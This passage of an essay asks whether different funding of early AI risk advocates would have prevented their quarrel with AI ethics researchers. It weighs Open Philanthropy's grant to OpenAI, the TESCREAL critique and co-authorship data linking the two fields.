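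Landau-Taylor's history is less reliable in places. He describes the Future of Life Institute as funded by Open Philanthropy, but Open Philanthropy's 2015 grant came months after the Puerto Rico conference. The conference may have brought Musk and Sutskever closer together, but it did not give them their interest in AI. Musk had already spoken about the dangers of AI, and Sutskever was already a well-known neural network researcher. Landau-Taylor is more reliable on the early investments in DeepMind and the recruitment of staff, because those involved money and people as well as ideas.

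### Would the laboratories have come anyway?

In the advocates' defence, Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. Facebook, IBM and Microsoft were also investing in AI research and could see for themselves that it might be profitable. Deep learning was starting to work, so talented researchers and large companies would have pursued it whatever Bostrom wrote. This is a good reason to think someone would have built powerful AI eventually. It is a weaker defence of the advocates' part in founding particular laboratories, because a laboratory that starts a few years earlier or hires better people can change how fast everyone else moves.

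In the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant, who had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, gave "effectively 0%" to the possibility that OpenAI would not have started without Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant. He thought that without the grant OpenAI would probably have run short of money sooner and set up its for-profit company before 2019, or its other donors would have given more. He must be right about the start, because OpenAI was already more than a year old when Open Philanthropy announced the grant.

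Another participant replied that research is unpredictable and money buys more attempts. He imagined attempts costing $1 million each, with perhaps a 1 per cent chance of a breakthrough that would attract large investors. On those invented numbers, $30 million would give about a 26 per cent chance of at least one success. But he accepted that the grant would add little if OpenAI already had access to much more money, and it had been promised up to $1 billion. The first participant added that investors often pay for modest progress and an exciting story, so OpenAI would not have needed a breakthrough to survive. The grant therefore probably sped up OpenAI's progress only slightly.

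### Influence from inside

If OpenAI would have succeeded anyway, a seat on its board could have been worth having. Open Philanthropy was right in 2017 that the laboratory might become extremely important. According to the same discussion, while Karnofsky was on the board he made room for concerns about safety and governance and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. It is very hard to tell what they would have done without him. Nobody in the discussion named a decision he had changed, though one person noted that the law might limit what people could say.

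In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to found a rival, Anthropic. Karnofsky, who was married to Daniela, gave up his OpenAI board seat because of the conflict of interest. Helen Toner, who had worked for him, replaced him. In 2023 she and other board members tried to remove Altman as chief executive, but failed within days. Open Philanthropy's allies had formal power over OpenAI through the seat but lacked the support among its staff and investors to use it.

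Open Philanthropy could not have foreseen all this in 2017, but it knew that OpenAI had plenty of other money. One participant in the discussion recalled that Altman was happy for the charity to join and would not have minded if it said no. Karnofsky could advise OpenAI and vote on its board, but he could not put much pressure on it by threatening to withdraw funding.

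## How much of the quarrel with AI ethics researchers could have been avoided

By 2021, when Karnofsky left OpenAI's board, AI ethics researchers and AI risk advocates were openly hostile to each other. Funding the early advocates through a research council from 2005 would have prevented much of the quarrel if the ethics researchers mainly object to the donors. It would have made little difference if they mainly reject the idea that a future catastrophe deserves priority over present harms.

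The most sweeping criticism comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics research team, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who writes about human extinction. In a 2024 paper they grouped seven movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, under the acronym TESCREAL, and argued that they drive the race to build general AI. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and the sociologist Alondra Nelson made a milder case in *Science* in 2023. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), they argued that the technical research that dominates AI safety can't settle how society should hold AI companies accountable. Carla Zoe Cremer, at Bostrom's institute, and Luke Kemp, at the Cambridge centre, studied existential risk themselves, and in late 2021 they published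 a paper criticising the field's methods.

Between them, these critics object to the advocates' funders, ties to AI companies, social circle and ideology, and to the priority the advocates give to the future.

### Donors and AI companies

Gebru and Torres name Thiel, Tallinn, Musk and Dustin Moskovitz, whose Facebook money funded Open Philanthropy, among the current and former billionaires behind these movements. They claim that such people have contributed tens of billions of dollars, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper. Very little of that can have gone to research on AI risk, since the whole field expected to spend about $9 million in 2017. Their list also includes Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants AI development to go faster. But a few very rich men from the technology industry did pay for much of the advocates' work, and public grants would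 have removed this complaint.

Cremer and Kemp worried more about how few people controlled the money. They had shown drafts of their paper to about 20 reviewers. Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had privately warned them that criticising leading effective altruists could cost researchers their funding from Open Philanthropy and similar donors. She said she did not know whether the fear was justified. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, replied by publicly offering to fund critics. Another effective altruist pointed out that the Cambridge centre did not appear in Open Philanthropy's list of grants, so Open Philanthropy had no funding there to cut.

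Cremer wanted the movement to break up its large funding bodies and rely less on technology billionaires. Several independent funders would probably have eased the fear, but a single research council might not have, because academic panels also push applicants towards safe topics. Cremer and Kemp agreed with parts of the outlook they criticised, so their criticism was more a dispute within the movement than part of the quarrel with AI ethics researchers.

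In Salon, Torres traces the patrons' money into the AI companies. Thiel gave DeepMind $1.85 million to get started, and Tallinn invested the following year. In 2021 Tallinn contributed $25 million to Anthropic and led its $124 million fundraising round. Torres also quotes Sam Altman, who credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in general AI and helping DeepMind get funding. Torres acknowledges that Altman was partly teasing but thinks he was right, and concludes that governments should stop listening to the people who helped start the AI race.

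A public grant to the Singularity Institute would not have stopped Thiel or Tallinn from investing in AI companies, since they would still have been rich. But Yudkowsky's writing convinced Tallinn of the danger, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind asked Thiel for money after speaking at a Singularity Summit. To avoid this complaint, the advocates would have needed a different audience as well as a different funder.

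Gebru and Torres also object to the companies' conduct. They argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify what people should and should not use it for. They add that companies racing to build one can call themselves safety organisations while avoiding responsibility for harm to workers and users. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, blame the people who control the technology for its greatest risks. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* criticises AI companies for skewing debates about AI's effects on society by constantly announcing that general AI is close. Companies would have had commercial reasons to make such promises even if the Singularity Institute had never existed. A different funder might have kept the advocates out of this argument but would not have ended it.

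### Social circle, ideology and priorities

In 2020 Cremer warned about what she called "value-alignment" among effective altruists. *How Democratic Is Effective Altruism Really?*, an essay by someone once closely involved in the movement, defines this as extreme intellectual conformity. Money was not the only cause of this conformity. When Cremer and Kemp circulated their drafts, the best predictor of a hostile response was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. Gebru and Torres accuse the wider community of discriminatory attitudes and an obsession with IQ. Lazar and Nelson want a wider range of people to help decide what makes AI safe.

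Data & Society also describes a study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues of how the AI safety community grew and became dominant in debates on regulation. They found that the community used online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. Donors paid for much of this, but the forums began as places for people with similar interests to talk and would probably have existed without large gifts.

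A public funder might have brought the early advocates into contact with people who disagreed with them, as a centre for nanotechnology and society would have done. It could not have prevented the racist email that Bostrom wrote nine years before he had an institute. Public money also does not guarantee a wider range of perspectives. When the British government announced an advisory board for its Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, it described the board as "spanning AI Research and National Security", according to the Edinburgh Futures Institute. The agenda that Lazar and Nelson found too narrow already had money from governments as well as companies.

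The complaint about ideology depends even less on who paid. Gebru and Torres trace transhumanism to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. In their account, a second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer similar improvements within a single generation. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, blames this tradition for racist and sexist attitudes that persist among people trying to build general AI. Gebru and Torres also compare the movement to a religion that promises both paradise and doom, and object that its leading figures think the possible benefits justify the danger.

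In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label explains anything, since it covers a loosely connected group of beliefs. A person can fear a badly designed machine without wanting to become post-human, and disreputable origins do not make an argument false. But even if the accusation is unfair, a different funder would not have prevented it. The European Union's ENHANCE project even put public money into human enhancement, the interest that Gebru and Torres find most suspect.

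Many critics think the advocates worry about the wrong things. In June 2023 Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, wrote that claims about extinction were scary because they were redirecting the conversation about AI's effects. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint from inside the industry, calling it absurd to spend all our time debating extinction. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf said it was contradictory to claim that future AI is dangerous enough to need regulation but that existing harms do not warrant any. She argued that a society unable to prevent algorithmic discrimination is poorly prepared to control anything worse.

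Public funding might have made the dispute over priorities worse. A research council has a limited budget, so a grant to study extinction could have displaced a grant to study discrimination. If the Singularity Institute had refused Thiel's donations, that money would have been much less likely than a research council's to go to research on discrimination.

AI risk advocates also have complaints about AI ethics researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the objection that ethics researchers call for justice or inclusion without telling engineers what to change. Engineers could make this objection regardless of who paid them.

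### An upper and a lower bound

Counted once each, the critics' main complaints come to 13:

| Kind | Complaints | Number | Would another funder have removed them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrons | Billionaires pay for the movement; a few donors control a field | 2 | Mostly |
| Company ties | Advocates helped start AI companies; companies use talk of safety to avoid responsibility; their systems are too general to test; the people in control are the greatest danger | 4 | Partly |
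| Social circle | Conformity; discriminatory attitudes; too little variety among the people who define safety | 3 | Partly |
| Ideology | Roots in eugenics; a promised utopia that justifies the danger | 2 | No |
| Priorities | Distant dangers draw attention from present harms; some people want regulation only for future AI | 2 | No |

Six of the 13 complaints were about patrons or companies, so a different coalition could have prevented at most those six. Even that figure overstates funding's role in the rift, because companies would have attracted some of these complaints anyway.

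We can estimate a lower bound from how critics responded when people who did not depend on the early advocates' patrons gave the same warning. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024) names Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning, as the statement's lead signatories. Both were famous for their research long before they gave such warnings, and neither owed his reputation to Thiel or Tallinn.

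Critics were not won over. Lazar and colleagues replied the same day that the statement came from "a powerful group of AI technologists". Undark asked whether people should be worried that those who design and deploy AI were now warning about it. Lajoie and Sridhar, two researchers at Mila, the institute Bengio founded in Montreal, argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that making extinction a global priority would probably be a distraction. Distrust of Bengio's donors is unlikely to explain their response, since they worked at his institute.

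The test is imperfect. Hinton had left Google only weeks earlier, and Goudarzi (2023) lists Altman and Hassabis among the more than 350 signatories. The critics were answering the whole group, so we can't tell from their replies how they would have treated Hinton and Bengio alone. That October the two men were listed first on a paper warning of an "irreversible loss of human control". Their co-authors included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, so reactions to that paper would make a better test.

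The complaint about priorities clearly persisted when different people gave the warning. The complaint about companies persisted too, though perhaps only because company leaders had signed the warning. Only the complaints about donors clearly lose their force when someone like Bengio gives it. Those are two of the 13 complaints, so about 15 per cent is a lower bound on the share of the quarrel that could have been avoided.

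Both bounds are estimates. Gebru and Torres supply about half of the complaints, so choosing different texts would change the proportions. Counting complaints also gives an objection to people's interest in IQ the same weight as the charge that talk of safety protects companies from blame. Better relations with critics might also have broadened the advocates' social circle, which would raise the upper bound.

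The complaints also reinforce one another. Someone who sees Altman's name under a warning about extinction is more likely to suspect that the warning is a distraction from his company's conduct. Without the company ties, the argument about priorities might have continued with much less anger. But people who reject the advocates' priorities might have objected to any donor.

Changing funders alone would probably have achieved something close to the lower bound. To get near the upper bound, the advocates would also have had to keep their distance from the people starting AI companies.

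### Technology money in AI ethics

AI ethics researchers took technology money too. In 2017 the MIT Media Lab announced a $27 million initiative, to which LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, which draws on the fortune of eBay's founder, each promised $10 million. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which published Jaiswal's summary, lists the Partnership on AI as a partner. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other companies set up the Partnership. Data & Society recommends an AI safety evaluation method developed by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, many of whom worked for Google DeepMind.

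Gebru worked for Google until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. Her case shows that people can take a technology company's money and still criticise it. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, gave OpenAI money and joined its board, and few leading advocates criticised the laboratories publicly before 2022. The critics therefore had a reason to judge the two groups differently, even though both had accepted technology money. This difference also suggests that the advocates could have kept their donors and still earned some trust by criticising AI companies earlier and more openly.

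### Attempts to bring the two sides together

Some of the earliest proposals for cooperation came from people at universities. In 2019 Stephen Cave, who directed the Leverhulme centre at Cambridge, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called on researchers to connect near-term and long-term concerns about AI. The next year Carina Prunkl of Oxford and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge argued that the division between the two hid several separate disagreements. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* cites their article on past conflict between the groups and proposes research on goals they share.

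These proposals fit the idea that working at a university on charitable money encourages people to take both kinds of harm seriously. Cave's centre did not depend on a technology fortune, and its subject was the future of AI in general. But open hostility began at about the time the proposals appeared. The universities had produced people willing to cooperate, but too few or too late to prevent the rift.

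In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a workshop at Stanford that brought AI safety researchers together with specialists in fairness, accountability and transparency. Stanford HAI (2024) reports that he wanted to combine deep technical work with an equally deep understanding of society. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, whether it deals with bias, privacy or a future system beyond human control.

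Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how far apart AI safety and AI ethics are. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, checked the results with a language model, and kept 6,442. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety and 2,959 as purely about ethics, while 609 matched terms from both lists. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

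They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. They also checked how many pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were linked by a chain of up to five collaborations. Only 16.9 per cent were, compared with 21.5 per cent when they assigned the field labels at random.

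The separation is probably real, but the headline figure exaggerates it. Just over half of the authors on the map had worked on both subjects. The overall figure is also higher than the figure for either field, so it probably treats these mixed authors differently. Roytburg and Miller stress that a few well-connected people connect the fields, with the top 5 per cent of authors on 88.1 per cent of the shortest routes between them. But the share was still 86.4 per cent when the labels were assigned at random, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network rather than the division between safety and ethics.

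Fields can also be separate without being hostile, as heart surgery and dermatology are. Engineers with no interest in extinction probably wrote many of the safety papers, and the data begin in 2020, when the quarrel was already becoming open. Roytburg and Miller suspect that the barriers are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual", and mention separate conferences, departments and funding. If they are right, a different coalition might have helped. But they did not record who paid for the research, so they can't say how much of the separation is due to money.

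### Shared beliefs before shared money

One reply to blaming the funders is that the advocates and their patrons already agreed. Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, dates Bostrom's work for organised transhumanism to 1998, when he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 and argued in 2003 that reducing threats to humanity's expansion into space should be a top moral priority, all before James Martin funded his institute. Yudkowsky was likewise trying to bring about the Singularity years before Thiel supported him.

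In *TESCREAL*, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s and its great influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015. If this is right, the ideology was already several years old when the Singularity Institute began, but did not yet have the powerful backing that now alarms its critics. A research council that took over the institute's funding in 2005 would have been paying people who already held these beliefs.

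The example of the Oxford institute strengthens this reply. The institute had a university home and several kinds of funder, yet critics of the movement's ideology still treat Bostrom as one of the movement's central figures. His more conventional funding did not spare him their criticism, because they object to what he wrote.

But some funders had reasons other than shared beliefs, as Amlin's insurance project shows. Different funding could also have changed who joined the movement. Over 15 years, public grants might have attracted more lawyers, sociologists and specialists in discrimination, some of whom would have challenged the founders' views.

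Shared beliefs also explain the donations better than they explain the company ties. Yudkowsky believed that general AI could transform or destroy the world, which gave him a reason to welcome Thiel's support but did not oblige him to introduce Thiel to DeepMind.
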